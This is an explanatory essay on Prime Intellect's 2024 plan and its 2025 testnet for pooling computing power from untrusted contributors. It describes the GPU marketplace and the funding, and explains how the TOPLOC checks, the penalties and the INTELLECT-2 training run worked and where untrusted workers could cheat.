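# Prime Intellect's protocol and testnet for pooling computing power from untrusted contributors

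## The planned protocol and the GPU marketplace, 2024 to early 2025

Prime Intellect is an AI company in San Francisco that began in 2024 with a plan to let strangers train AI models together on pooled computers. The protocol is the software that coordinates them, and it appears in the company's code as Prime Protocol or Prime Network. It consists of a blockchain record of who contributed what and programs that run on contributors' machines. In 2025 the company ran a public trial version, the testnet, in connection with three projects that took place between February and July: SYNTHETIC-1, INTELLECT-2 and SYNTHETIC-2. In the year or so between the plan and the trial, the company built a business renting out other firms' chips.

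Those chips are GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once and run nearly all modern AI. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by adjusting them slightly after each batch of data. Inference means running the model to get output. Reinforcement learning needs both. The model answers the same problem many times, a program scores each answer (for example, by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem), and training then makes the better kinds of answer more likely. Each answer, together with the reasoning that led to it, is called a rollout.

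A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, under rules that stop any one of them from rewriting it alone. It can also store programs called smart contracts. These can, for example, hold a deposit and release it when set conditions are met, or issue tokens that people own and trade. In Prime Protocol, the company's code for the network, smart contracts based on the Ethereum blockchain manage the economic side. Developers usually test such contracts on a testnet, a trial blockchain whose coins have no monetary value.

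### Why strangers' computers are hard to use

Large AI companies train on thousands of identical GPUs in one place, connected by very fast cables. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-art in Decentralized Training* (2024) lists slow connections, mixed hardware, machines that come and go, and machines that fail as difficulties of training on scattered machines. In its example, a small model of one billion parameters produces two gigabytes of adjustments at every training step, which each machine ordinarily has to share before the next step can begin. Over a one-gigabit connection, this takes at least 16 seconds, during which the GPUs sit idle. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

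The company's list leaves out dishonest contributors, who matter as soon as contributing earns anything. Someone paid per answer can run a smaller, cheaper model than the one assigned, or make up the output.

### The April 2024 plan

Prime Intellect (2024) published a four-step plan on 22 April 2024. The company would first aggregate computing power from many providers, which it was already doing in a beta version. It would then develop software for training one model across many sites, and use that software to train open models for language, coding and science. Finally, it would create a protocol for "collective ownership of AI models". This was the most unusual promise in the announcement, and it depended on the first three steps because the models had to exist before people could share ownership of them.

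Vincent Weisser, who founded the company with Johannes Hagemann, explained the motive in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024). He said that academics lack computing capacity, the Silicon Valley giants work behind closed doors, and there is "no middle ground".

The announcement made generous but vague promises about ownership. Anyone would be able to contribute computing power, code or capital to the models and "share in their ownership and benefits". The protocol would reward contributions and enable collective governance of the models and the value they generate. Money would come from "programmable licenses". The company committed only to "exploring" governance frameworks, and it did not name a token.

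Its investors spoke more openly about tokens. In the press release that Prime Intellect (2024) issued the next day, a partner at the investment firm CoinFund spoke of "tokenized ownership", and the company now described some of the protocol's building blocks as "on-chain", meaning recorded on a blockchain. CoinFund's *Democratizing access to AI development* describes AI developers listing and tokenizing their models for collective ownership, with "tokenized compute" coming later.

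None of these texts defines a share or specifies whether it would carry votes, income or both. They also don't explain how an hour of GPU time would count compared with a thousand dollars or a useful piece of code, and they give no blockchain or date. Prime Intellect invited readers to sign up and "earn ownership in groundbreaking models", but added a disclaimer that the post was not an offer to sell securities.

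If anyone can download an open model and run it for free, its owners have little to sell. Programmable licences were presumably meant to solve this, perhaps through contracts that charge commercial users, but such licences would make the models less open than "open" normally implies. The company did not discuss this conflict. A year later, *What Is Prime Intellect?* (2025), from the crypto publication blocmates, still described no mechanism, stating only that the protocol allows for "the financialization of AI models".

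### The marketplace

The first step of the plan quickly became a real business. Prime Intellect opened its marketplace to the public on 1 July 2024, offering GPUs from 12 cloud companies through one account (Prime Intellect 2024). In the interview with Rowe, Weisser compared using it to "finding a flight or hotel". The marketplace was meant to improve on a market in which an hour on an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, cost from $1.20 to $18 depending on the provider, while expensive GPUs stood idle for 20 to 50 per cent of the time or more. It offered H100s at $1.50 to $4 an hour, helped by some cheap supply that the company had itself, and customers could rent up to eight GPUs at once. On its home page that July, Prime Intellect advertised that it added no fees to the clouds' own prices and scored each cloud's speed and reliability.

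Individuals could not yet offer their own GPUs, but the company listed this as an upcoming feature. The only thing it said about the protocol was that a first experiment was in development.

Business grew through the autumn. In its investor update for October 2024, Prime Intellect (2024) reported that customers spent $332,000 on the platform that month, up from $248,000 in September. It counted 2,671 sign-ups, 1,351 GPU orders and 524 new paying customers, compared with 229 new paying customers in September. Much of the money presumably went to the cloud providers. If customers had spent it all on H100s at the advertised prices, it would have kept between about 110 and 300 of them running around the clock. That is a respectable start for a young company, but very little computing power by the standards of AI training.

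Prime Intellect presented its GPU marketplace as the first step towards the planned protocol. Both gather GPUs from many places, but the arrangements between the people involved have little in common.

| | Marketplace | Planned protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits suppliers | Prime Intellect, which connects each cloud company to its platform | No gatekeeper: anyone can contribute |
| Why anyone trusts them | They are established businesses, and Prime Intellect scores their reliability | The system has to check their work; the 2024 plan did not say how |
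| Who pays whom | The customer pays for GPU time, at the cloud's price | The protocol rewards contributors; the source of the money is unclear |
| Who owns the resulting model | The customer who trained it | The contributors jointly, in shares nobody had defined |

The sales figures show that people wanted cheap GPUs from known suppliers. They are not much evidence about whether a permissionless network would work, because anybody with suitable hardware can join one without a contract or identity check. A cloud company that sold fake GPU time would lose its customers and could be sued, but an anonymous contributor with a gaming PC faces neither threat.

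### Backing from crypto investors

The plan's funding came largely from supporters of decentralised networks. Two blockchain investment firms, Distributed Global and CoinFund, led the $5.5 million seed round in April 2024. Prime Intellect also named as investors the funds Compound and Collab+Currency, as well as Juan Benet and his company Protocol Labs. Benet created Filecoin, a blockchain network that pays people for spare disk space and was one of the closest precedents for the protocol. The individual backers were more mixed, and included Clem Delangue of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Dylan Patel of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Erik Voorhees of the crypto exchange ShapeShift, and Ben Fielding of Gensyn, which was building its own decentralised AI network.

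The founders came from the same two fields. Hagemann had built software for distributed training at the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Weisser had helped start VitaDAO, an online collective that funds longevity research, and had led product and AI at Molecule, a platform for intellectual property in biotechnology. The company listed "tokenizing and rethinking intellectual property" among its team's skills, and shared ownership of AI models looks like an extension of that work.

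By September Prime Intellect was advertising for an engineer to lead the protocol's design. *Founding Protocol Engineer* (2024) asked for someone who had deployed reliable smart contracts on major blockchains such as Ethereum and who could make the design "collusion-resistant", meaning that contributors could not beat it by conspiring. The pay would include "equity and token incentives". In April only an investor had mentioned tokens. Now the company did so itself, but it did not say what the token would do. The October investor update still listed the post, so the company was evidently still looking for someone to lead the work, though some of it may already have begun. The update also announced a protocol event for 12 November, during Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference.

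### The comparison with Bitcoin

The company's fullest argument for paying contributors comes near the end of *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes how 30 contributors supplied the machines to train a 10-billion-parameter model in October and November 2024, on up to 112 H100s at a time across three continents. In practice, the contributors were selected. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1* invited anyone to take part, but through the company's own platform, with easier use of people's own hardware to follow later. The machines were H100 servers on a shared private network.

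Jaghouar and colleagues argue that computing power is concentrating in a few companies and states, and that open-source AI cannot keep up without a comparable supply. They cite Bitcoin as evidence that such a supply could appear. They write that its network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years because the incentives were right, and Ethereum reached a similar size. With suitable incentives and technology, they suggest, volunteers' pooled machines might one day outgrow the largest data centre a single company could build.

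Bitcoin's history shows that people will buy and run enormous amounts of hardware if a network pays them to, but its work is unusually well suited to strangers. A miner adds a number to a batch of transactions and runs the result through a fixed formula, trying different numbers until the output falls below a set threshold. Finding such a number takes an astronomical quantity of guesses, but any laptop can check it with one calculation, so there is no point in submitting a false answer. Miners also don't need to cooperate on the calculation. They only have to hear about the latest batch and announce their successes, so an ordinary internet connection is enough.

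AI work has neither property. The obvious way to check that a machine ran the right model is to run the model again, which at worst doubles the computation. Even then the two results may not match, because GPU operations are typically non-deterministic, as Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* explains. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. A checker has to distinguish these harmless differences from those caused by using a cheaper model, with much less computation than the original work took. Prime Intellect did not introduce its method for doing this, TOPLOC, until January 2025.

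Slow connections are also a problem, though INTELLECT-1 partly solved it. Links inside a data centre can carry up to 3.2 terabits per second, while Jaghouar and colleagues had between 0.5 and 4 gigabits per second. They used DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind in which each site trains alone for a while and the sites then combine their changes. Sites trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and with machines on three continents an exchange typically took just under eight minutes, so the GPUs were computing for 83 per cent of the time, which is a tolerable loss. But training becomes less efficient as more participants join, unlike Bitcoin mining, where an extra miner's guesses are as good as anyone else's. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5, and roughly extrapolates this to a factor of six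 at 10,000 sites.

Reinforcement learning works better over slow connections, because a machine that produces rollouts can work by itself and send in finished text, but this does not make the text trustworthy. The lack of a check that takes little computation therefore looks like the more serious gap in the analogy with Bitcoin, at least for a network that admits anyone. Epoch AI is less worried, and expects that problems of trust and coordination will not ultimately stop large-scale training. It uses Bitcoin as one yardstick for how far such networks might grow, but estimates that the whole Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre. The 10 gigawatts in the INTELLECT-1 paper therefore overstate what the same money would buy in AI by roughly a factor of ten.

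Bitcoin rewards miners with new coins that the network creates, so it needs no customer for their guesses. An AI protocol can reward contributors the same way with a token, whose value depends on what buyers think the network is worth, or it can find people who will pay for the models. In 2024 Prime Intellect had not said which it would do.

### The February 2025 round

Investors put in another $15 million at the end of February 2025, which brought the total to more than $20 million. Founders Fund, a large general venture capital firm, led the round, and Menlo Ventures and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy joined it. The funding had shifted from crypto funds towards mainstream technology investors, but some crypto investors still took part. ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025) lists Sandeep Nailwal of the blockchain company Polygon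 among them.

Prime Intellect's public statements from this period have to be partly reconstructed, because the company has since revised some of its old posts. Its April 2024 essay on decentralised training, for example, is now titled *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) and uses "distributed" in place of "decentralized" almost throughout, but still carries its original date. The funding announcement, titled *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) on the company's website in 2026, doesn't mention a protocol or shared ownership. This wording is probably not original either, since Prime Intellect also used the slogan "open superintelligence stack" to announce a $130 million round in 2026.

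Reports from the time record a different pitch. On 1 March 2025 ChainCatcher wrote that the company was building "a peer-to-peer protocol focused on computation and intelligence", for open-source AI that people would create and share collectively. Users' posts on Binance Square contain nearly the same phrase. They are a weak source, but they link to the company's announcement. One lists collective ownership among the next steps, with new revenue models that would benefit contributors. The ownership promised in April 2024 was therefore very likely still part of the plan when Founders Fund invested. SYNTHETIC-1 was already under way by then. Prime Intellect's blog index dates its launch to 6 February and its first data release to 20 February.

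## How the 2025 testnet admitted machines and checked their work

The testnet was running by the spring of 2025, but its exact opening date is uncertain. On 15 April Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-2, a project to improve a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and announced that anyone could "permissionlessly contribute" computing power. The project's technical report, published in May, lists a "Protocol Testnet" among the components. Prime Intellect's blog index contains no separate announcement of the testnet. The April post, in the version online in 2026, does not mention it either, but the company may have edited the post, as it did other old ones. The public testnet probably opened together with INTELLECT-2, but parts of the software may have been in use earlier.

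The testnet's blockchain is also not confirmed, but it was probably Base, an Ethereum-compatible network from the crypto exchange Coinbase. The company's report calls it only a "decentralized ledger". An undated article by defi-kai, *Prime Intellect's case for decentralized AI*, places the testnet on Base and mentions a plan to move to a dedicated network later. The company's code is Ethereum-based and requires workers to hold a little "testnet ETH", the trial version of Ethereum's coin, which is consistent with Base but equally consistent with other Ethereum networks.

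According to one undated copy of the Prime Protocol README, the introductory page that comes with the code, developers can only run the protocol locally. This cannot describe INTELLECT-2, whose contributors had to register on a shared ledger, so that copy probably either predates the April launch or refers to developers who wanted to set up their own network.

### How a machine joined

In INTELLECT-2, outside contributors' machines only produced rollouts, while the company's own cluster did the training. Producing rollouts takes much less memory than training, and according to the April post, a machine with four RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, was enough. Each card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the model's 62 gigabytes of parameters and leave some memory for computation.

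The contributor installed the worker software, which detected the machine's GPUs, memory and storage, tested its internet connection and listed any problems in a log. The software needed direct access to Docker, a program that runs other programs in isolated containers, so it couldn't run on clusters managed by Kubernetes, a common system that doesn't give users that access. Prime Intellect was working on a version for those clusters.

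A suitable machine then sent its hardware details and internet address to the discovery service, a simple database of available machines, and registered on the ledger at the same time. The orchestrator, the server that ran the pool, regularly checked the discovery service for new machines and sent them invitations. Workers did not need the orchestrator's address in advance, which made it harder for attackers to find the server and flood it with traffic.

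Each invitation carried a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The signature covered the machine's ledger address, so no other machine could use the invitation. It also covered the compute pool, which is the group of machines that serve one run, and the pool's compute domain, which is the category of AI task, such as synthetic data generation or reinforcement learning. Once the ledger validated the invitation, the machine became an active member of the pool.

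From then on the worker sent regular heartbeats, short signals that it was still running, and the orchestrator replied with tasks. For each task, the worker set up a Docker container with the right settings. If a machine missed too many heartbeats, the orchestrator marked it as dead and removed it from the ledger. A machine that came back had to register again and wait for another invitation.

During the run, workers looked up which training step still lacked rollouts and downloaded a recent version of the model from the company's relay servers. They compared the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one from the trainer, because a worker with a damaged copy could be penalized for an honest mistake. Workers kept the model in storage that outlasted individual containers, so they did not have to download all 62 gigabytes again after a restart.

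Contributors had to trust the company too, since their machines ran whatever containers the orchestrator sent. For coding problems, the machines also ran programs the model had written, although the company applied some isolation and cleaning to that code. The README for Prime Protocol says only that the company was still developing its practices for protecting workers' secret keys.

### What the ledger recorded

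The ledger held a small part of the testnet's data:

| Information | Where the testnet kept it |
|---|---|
| Who owns a run, which machines belong to it, what they contributed | Ledger |
| Hardware details and internet addresses | Discovery service |
| Heartbeats, tasks and logs | Orchestrator |
| Rollouts | Remote file storage, with an event on the ledger to announce each upload |
| Model parameters | Trainer and relay servers |

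Keeping internet addresses off the public record protected contributors from attack. Rollouts and model files are simply too large for a blockchain.

In this table, the owner of a run is whoever holds the ledger address that controls its pool. This differs from the shared ownership of models that the company promised in 2024. Calculating shares in a model would require a record of contributions, but the testnet's design, as the company's report describes it, has no step that turns contributions into shares.

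### TOPLOC, step by step

When a worker uploaded a file of rollouts, an event on the ledger prompted the validators to check it. Their main tool was TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues introduced in *TOPLOC* (2025). It addresses how to check someone else's AI computation without repeating all of it, a problem that Bitcoin avoids.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through many layers of calculation. The last layer produces a list of numbers, called the final hidden state, which the model uses to compute the probability of every possible next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Ong and colleagues tested, this list has 4,096 numbers. Another model that reads the same text will produce a very different list, so the list can serve as a fingerprint of the model.

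1. After every 32 tokens, the worker picks out the 128 largest numbers in the list, ignoring plus and minus signs, and notes their positions.
2. It compresses them into a proof. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points with different x-values, so the worker treats positions as x and numbers as y, and stores only the polynomial's coefficients. The calculation uses remainders of whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors.
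3. The worker submits the proof along with the text. It is now committed to those numbers.
4. The validator runs the assigned model on the finished text, finds the 128 largest numbers for itself, and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives at the same positions.

The last step is fast because the validator already has the whole text and can process it in a single pass through the model. A worker generating 5,000 tokens needs about 5,000 passes, one after another, since each token depends on those before it. It spends most of that time moving the model's parameters from memory to the processor. Prime Intellect says checking the text can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

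Each proof takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the 262 kilobytes that the full lists would need. In INTELLECT-2, making the proofs slowed workers by only about 1 per cent. The cryptographic alternative, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct, is far slower. Ong and colleagues calculate that for a model of 13 billion parameters, one such method, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to check it.

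TOPLOC must also tolerate small rounding differences between honest machines. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. At the 16-bit precision common for language models, a proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents agree, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

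Ong and colleagues report that these thresholds caught every change of model, prompt or precision they tested, without a false alarm. Honest computations on different GPUs and with different software never produced more than 28 mismatched exponents. Substituting another model produced at least 125, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67.

But the cheats in these tests were fairly crude. A worker in INTELLECT-2 was supposed to run the model at 16-bit precision, and the obvious way to save money was to run it at 8 bits. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between the two, and suspect that TOPLOC can tell them apart reliably only if the worker and the validator use the same hardware setup and software. The testnet accepted many kinds of hardware. Prime Intellect later wrote that TOPLOC reliably detects models with reduced precision,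 but gave no new measurements. The length of an answer could also matter, because small errors build up as it grows. The TOPLOC paper gives detailed error counts for the 2,048th token, while INTELLECT-2 allowed sequences of up to about 32,000 tokens.

A worker could also skip a download and keep using an older version of the model. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters only slightly at each step, and Ong and colleagues say that slight updates are significantly harder to detect. Using an older version would probably do little damage, since in Prime Intellect's preliminary experiments with a smaller model, training worked as well with rollouts from a model four steps old as with fresh ones.

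### Cheats that TOPLOC misses

TOPLOC's most serious gap is that it checks how the model processed a text but does not verify which model generated it. A cheater can generate the answer with a small model, then run the large model over it once, just as the validator does. The resulting proof is genuine, but the cheater has skipped generating the answer with the large model, which is the slow, compute-intensive part of the work. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper.

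For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect therefore added a check on token sampling. Validators looked at the probabilities the large model gave to the tokens in the text. Most of these are close to 1 if the large model wrote the text, but if a smaller model wrote it, a second cluster appears near 0, made up of tokens the large model would hardly ever have chosen. The test is sensible, but it must work less well the more closely the small model resembles the large one, and the report gives no error rates. In June, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) reported that the original TOPLOC could not yet detect changes in sampling, and announced a successor to deal with them.

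A simpler way to cheat is to stop early, because long answers take more computation and a worker paid per answer gains by cutting them short. Validators accepted an answer only if it reached the maximum length or ended with the token that marks the end of a text. Because a cheater could insert that token anywhere, validators also required the model to give it a probability above 0.1 at that point.

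Workers might also choose easy problems, or submit ones they had already solved. To prevent this, the software selected problems with a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The seed followed a fixed formula:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

The node address is a large number that identifies the worker on the ledger. It gives different workers different problems, and the other two terms change the selection at each training step and after each submission. Validators could repeat the selection to check whether the worker had answered the right problems. However, addresses are free to create and the problem set is public, so a cheater could generate thousands of addresses and register the one that would receive the easiest problems. This may not be worth much effort, because the advantage would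 last only for the steps the cheater had planned for.

The remaining checks dealt with the submitted data. Rewards and other reported values had to fall within set limits, so a worker could not claim an absurdly high score that would distort training. Files had to be in the right format so they would not crash the trainer. But workers graded their own answers, and none of the checks in the report regraded them. A worker could report a wrong answer as correct, and the resulting reward of 1 would be well within the limits. Unless the company had a safeguard that it did not describe, this looks like an easier way to corrupt the training than faking the model's calculations.

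### What a cheater could lose

Validators saved more time by checking only a random selection of batches. Prime Intellect argues that workers will still be honest about every batch, since they can't predict which ones the validators will check and want to avoid a penalty. Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty.

Suppose a worker earns a reward *R* for each accepted batch, and cheating saves an amount *s* in computing costs. Validators check a fraction *q* of batches. If they discover a cheat, the worker loses the reward and pays a penalty *P*. On average, cheating saves *s* and costs *q*(*R* + *P*) per batch, so it does not pay when

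*q*(*R* + *P*) > *s*

With a reward of 1, a saving of 0.6 from cheating and checks on one batch in ten, the penalty must exceed 5, assuming a check always detects cheating. A worker who is caught would therefore have to lose more than five batches' pay on top of the reward for the bad batch. If checks detect cheating only half the time, the penalty must exceed 11. Without any penalty, validators would have to check more than 60 per cent of batches, even with a perfect test.

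Prime Intellect's report says the protocol "slashed and evicted" a worker for a rejected file, but does not say how much the worker lost. The company's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) mentions only removal from the pool, and its SYNTHETIC-2 announcement uses slashing to mean that a worker loses its reward. If slashing takes only the reward for the rejected work, it adds nothing to *P*, and eviction has to provide the deterrent.

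Eviction was a light penalty on the testnet, though it can be a heavy one for a worker who expects to earn money for months. Any deposit in testnet coins was worthless, and an evicted cheater could create a new address for free, register again, wait for an invitation and download the model, which took about 14 minutes on average. The relay servers' firewall could block a machine's internet address, but that is also cheap to change. *P* was therefore worth perhaps an hour of GPU time, plus whatever value the contributor placed on a good record.

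The reward also gave contributors little reason to cheat, since anyone who wanted to save computing costs could have stayed away. Some may have hoped that their record would earn them real tokens later, which would have given them reason both to inflate it and to protect it. The testnet could show that the checks ran and rejected bad files, but it could not test whether they would deter people with money at stake. The calculation also leaves out saboteurs, who want to damage the model and may accept a loss to do so.

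### What stayed under the company's control

Prime Intellect ran everything except the ledger and the workers on central servers. It centralised the orchestrator and discovery service to simplify coordination, but acknowledges that they were potential single points of failure, limited the network's growth, and required a degree of trust that may not suit a permissionless system.

Prime Intellect used relay servers for security. Workers could have passed the model's parameters directly to one another, as people do with files on BitTorrent, but they would then have seen each other's internet addresses and could have used them to attack. The company would also have had to verify every piece of the file separately. It decided this was too complicated and risky for INTELLECT-2.

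The validators and the trainer were also trusted machines. The report does not explain this choice at length, but TOPLOC only verifies inference, so the company had no comparable way to check a stranger's training calculations. Validators decide who gets paid, so strangers in that role could approve their friends' bad work or reject good work from rivals, and someone would have to check their decisions too.

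The company planned to replace the orchestrator and discovery service with a peer-to-peer system using a distributed hash table, a directory split among the participating machines. Such tables are a proven way for machines to find each other without a central server, but they do not check the quality of the machines' work. The plan would therefore have removed the central directory without solving the harder problem of the validators.

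This central control also matters for AI policy. Clark (2025), writing a few days after the launch, points out that much of it assumes only a few organisations can gather enough computing power to train powerful systems, and suggests that "loose federations" might change this. The testnet spread the computing across many owners, but a regulator would still have found a single company in charge of the training and the membership list.

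The 2025 testnet was "permissionless" only in a limited sense. Anyone with suitable hardware could register, and the report describes no identity check, contract or human approval. In June Prime Intellect advertised SYNTHETIC-2 with the words "no waitlist, no permission required". But a machine could only start work after a company server had invited it, and the company could have stopped sending invitations at any time. A Bitcoin miner, by contrast, can join without an invitation from anyone.

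## The public runs of February to July 2025

### SYNTHETIC-1

Prime Intellect first used the protocol in a project that people could join only through the company's own platform. In the launch post, *SYNTHETIC-1* (6 February 2025), the company asked for computing power to build a dataset of worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that anyone can download. Developers train smaller models to imitate such answers, which are called reasoning traces. The company had collected 1.4 million tasks. More than half were maths problems, and the rest covered coding, software engineering, science and predicting a program's output.

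Contributed machines ran R1 on these tasks, and automatic graders compared maths answers with known solutions, ran tests on code, and used another model to judge answers to open-ended questions. Two weeks later, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) presented two million responses, of which about 900,000 had scored well enough to serve as training examples. The company trained a seven-billion-parameter model on these examples, and it mostly did better than a similar model trained on 114,000 traces, though not in Python programming. This is good evidence that the data was useful, but any rented cluster running R1 could have produced the same data.

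The launch post describes SYNTHETIC-1 as the first release "running entirely on our internal protocol testnet". The protocol used challenges to verify the claimed hardware of each machine that applied, then admitted the machine to the compute pool and assigned it tasks. Contributors could not yet use their own hardware, which the company promised for "later on". The post presents TOPLOC as the basis for the coming public testnet, and neither post mentions using it on the two million responses. Prime Intellect had therefore tested the software that admits machines and assigns work, but probably not TOPLOC, its method for catching workers that run the wrong model. The graders could not catch them either, because they would have accepted a correct answer from a cheaper model as R1's.

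Prime Intellect puts the contributed computing power at 60,000 exaFLOPs, or 6 × 10²² calculations. An H200, the data-centre chip that hosted R1, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, so the total equals roughly 17,000 GPU-hours at full speed. Six servers with eight H200s each could supply that in two weeks. GPUs run far below full speed when they generate text, so if the company counted only calculations actually performed, more servers were involved. The list of contributors has about 20 names, including the cloud company Lambda and an entry containing the word "internal", which presumably refers to Prime Intellect's own machines.

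### INTELLECT-2 and the cost of delay

In April, outsiders could contribute their own hardware for the first time. Prime Intellect's guide for contributors includes a log of a machine joining INTELLECT-2. The machine had to deposit 200 test tokens, supplied by the company, and then wait to be whitelisted. The wait lasted less than a minute, so approval was probably automatic, but the whitelist gave the company another way to reject machines.

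INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 coding problems. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the same GPUs alternate between producing rollouts and training on them, so every rollout comes from the newest version of the model. Many developers, including Prime Intellect, now use separate machines for rollouts because producing them takes so long, typically over 70 per cent of training time according to *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training software ROLL Flash. In this setup, called asynchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer can work on one batch while the other machines produce the next with a version of the model that is one step old. Sending each new version over the internet also takes time, so INTELLECT-2 trained on rollouts that were two steps old.

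The delay is tolerable because rollouts stay useful for some time. If a slightly outdated model solves a maths problem, its reasoning is still correct and the current model can learn from it. Delay is a bigger problem when machines train a model jointly, because they exchange adjustments to the parameters, and an adjustment fits only the version it was calculated for. Rollouts also lose value eventually, because as the two versions drift apart, the older model's answers become a poorer guide to the current model's strengths and mistakes.

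In a preliminary experiment, Prime Intellect found no harm from rollouts four steps old. The experiment repeated an earlier project, DeepScaleR, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could handle 2,048 tokens at a time. This was fairly weak evidence that such rollouts would be harmless for a 32-billion-parameter model that writes up to 32,000 tokens.

Later experiments found that delay can impair training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model learns more slowly at first when the trainer accepts older rollouts. *GAC* (2026) tested GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning behind INTELLECT-2. Ordinary GRPO lost accuracy with rollouts 16 steps old and collapsed at 32. With a correction, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 53.7 per cent at 16 steps, compared with 53.8 per cent without delay. *COPC* (2026) reports that another correction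 still helps at 64 steps.

Whether INTELLECT-2 was safely below these levels depends on whether *GAC* counts single updates or whole steps. Each INTELLECT-2 step contained eight parameter updates, so rollouts two steps old were about 16 updates behind. If *GAC* counts single updates, INTELLECT-2 was already in the range where ordinary GRPO degrades, though its unusually small updates should have reduced the harm. The newer corrections suggest that a network with slower connections could work as well.

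### One training step

For each step, the workers had to supply 4,096 usable answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. The relay servers took 14 minutes on average to send all workers the 62 gigabytes of parameters, at about 590 megabits per second. Workers with good connections received them sooner and could start early.

Prime Intellect carried out two main runs. The target answer length was 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in one and 2,000 to 10,000 in the other, which produced the released model. In the short-answer run, the first file of rollouts arrived about ten minutes after the transfer finished. Checking typically took less than a minute, partly because validators looked at only a random selection.

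| Minutes | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the model to all workers | 14 | 14 |
| Collecting a full batch of checked rollouts | 22 | 29 |
| Total before the trainer has the batch | 36 | 43 |
| Two steps of training | 44 | 42 |

The last two rows show why a delay of two steps was about right. The trainer had just enough older rollouts to keep it busy while workers received a new version of the model and sent back rollouts from it. Prime Intellect concludes that its training GPUs spent very little time idle, but gives no figure. In the long-answer run, the trainer was ready for a new batch every 21 minutes, while the workers took 29 minutes to fill one. Either the workers started the next batch before finishing the last, or the trainer sometimes had to wait.

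The workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, or roughly 80 per cent of the total. One reason is that many answers were useless for training. If all 16 answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, GRPO had no better answers to reinforce, and the workers had to try other problems until the batch was full. This filtering suits the protocol because it shifts work from the trusted cluster to machines that strangers can provide.

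### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

The new model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so even the largest gain amounts to less than one extra problem. Prime Intellect gives no margins of error, and some of these differences may be noise. The company says the gains were small because Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning, leaving little room for improvement, and that larger gains would require a better starting model or better data. It attributes the drop on IFEval to training only on maths and code. Both explanations are plausible,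 but the company did not test them.

The second goal was to let users set how long the model thinks. Each prompt gave a target length, and the reward fell as the answer moved away from it:

reward = task score − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer had a task score of 1 and lost 0.3 if its length missed the target by 1,000 tokens. If it missed by about 3,300 tokens, it was worth no more than a wrong answer of the right length. This penalty had worked with smaller models, but INTELLECT-2 did not learn to keep to its budget. Prime Intellect thinks the runs were too short, and is unsure whether a heavier penalty would have helped. In April, it had planned to assign short answers to weak machines and long ones to strong machines so that they would all finish at about the same time, but this does not work reliably if the model does not keep to its budget.

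The test scores reflect the training recipe more than the protocol. A model learns the same from a genuine rollout whoever produced it, so the same recipe on a rented cluster would presumably have brought the same small gains. The run's hardest technical problems also had little to do with relying on untrusted contributors. Larger models tended to become unstable during training and could collapse completely. Prime Intellect traced much of this to GRPO's formula, which limits how far one update can move the model towards a good answer but not how far it can push the model away from a bad one. Adding the missing limit made training much more stable, and would do the same in a single data centre.

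The timings are the more important result for the protocol. Over two weeks of experiments, scattered machines delivered enough rollouts to keep a training cluster busy, and rewards rose during training, which would have been unlikely if many of the rollouts had been junk. But the company did not report how many machines took part or how many files the validators rejected, and it did not repeat the run on trusted machines for comparison, so a moderate amount of bad data could have gone undetected.

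The network was also small. The report's acknowledgements name 18 contributors, and at least two of them, @samsja19 and @jackminong, are evidently Sami Jaghouar and Jack Min Ong, who co-wrote the report. Eight of the 18 names were already on the SYNTHETIC-1 list. Several of the names refer to crypto, which fits the company's early following.

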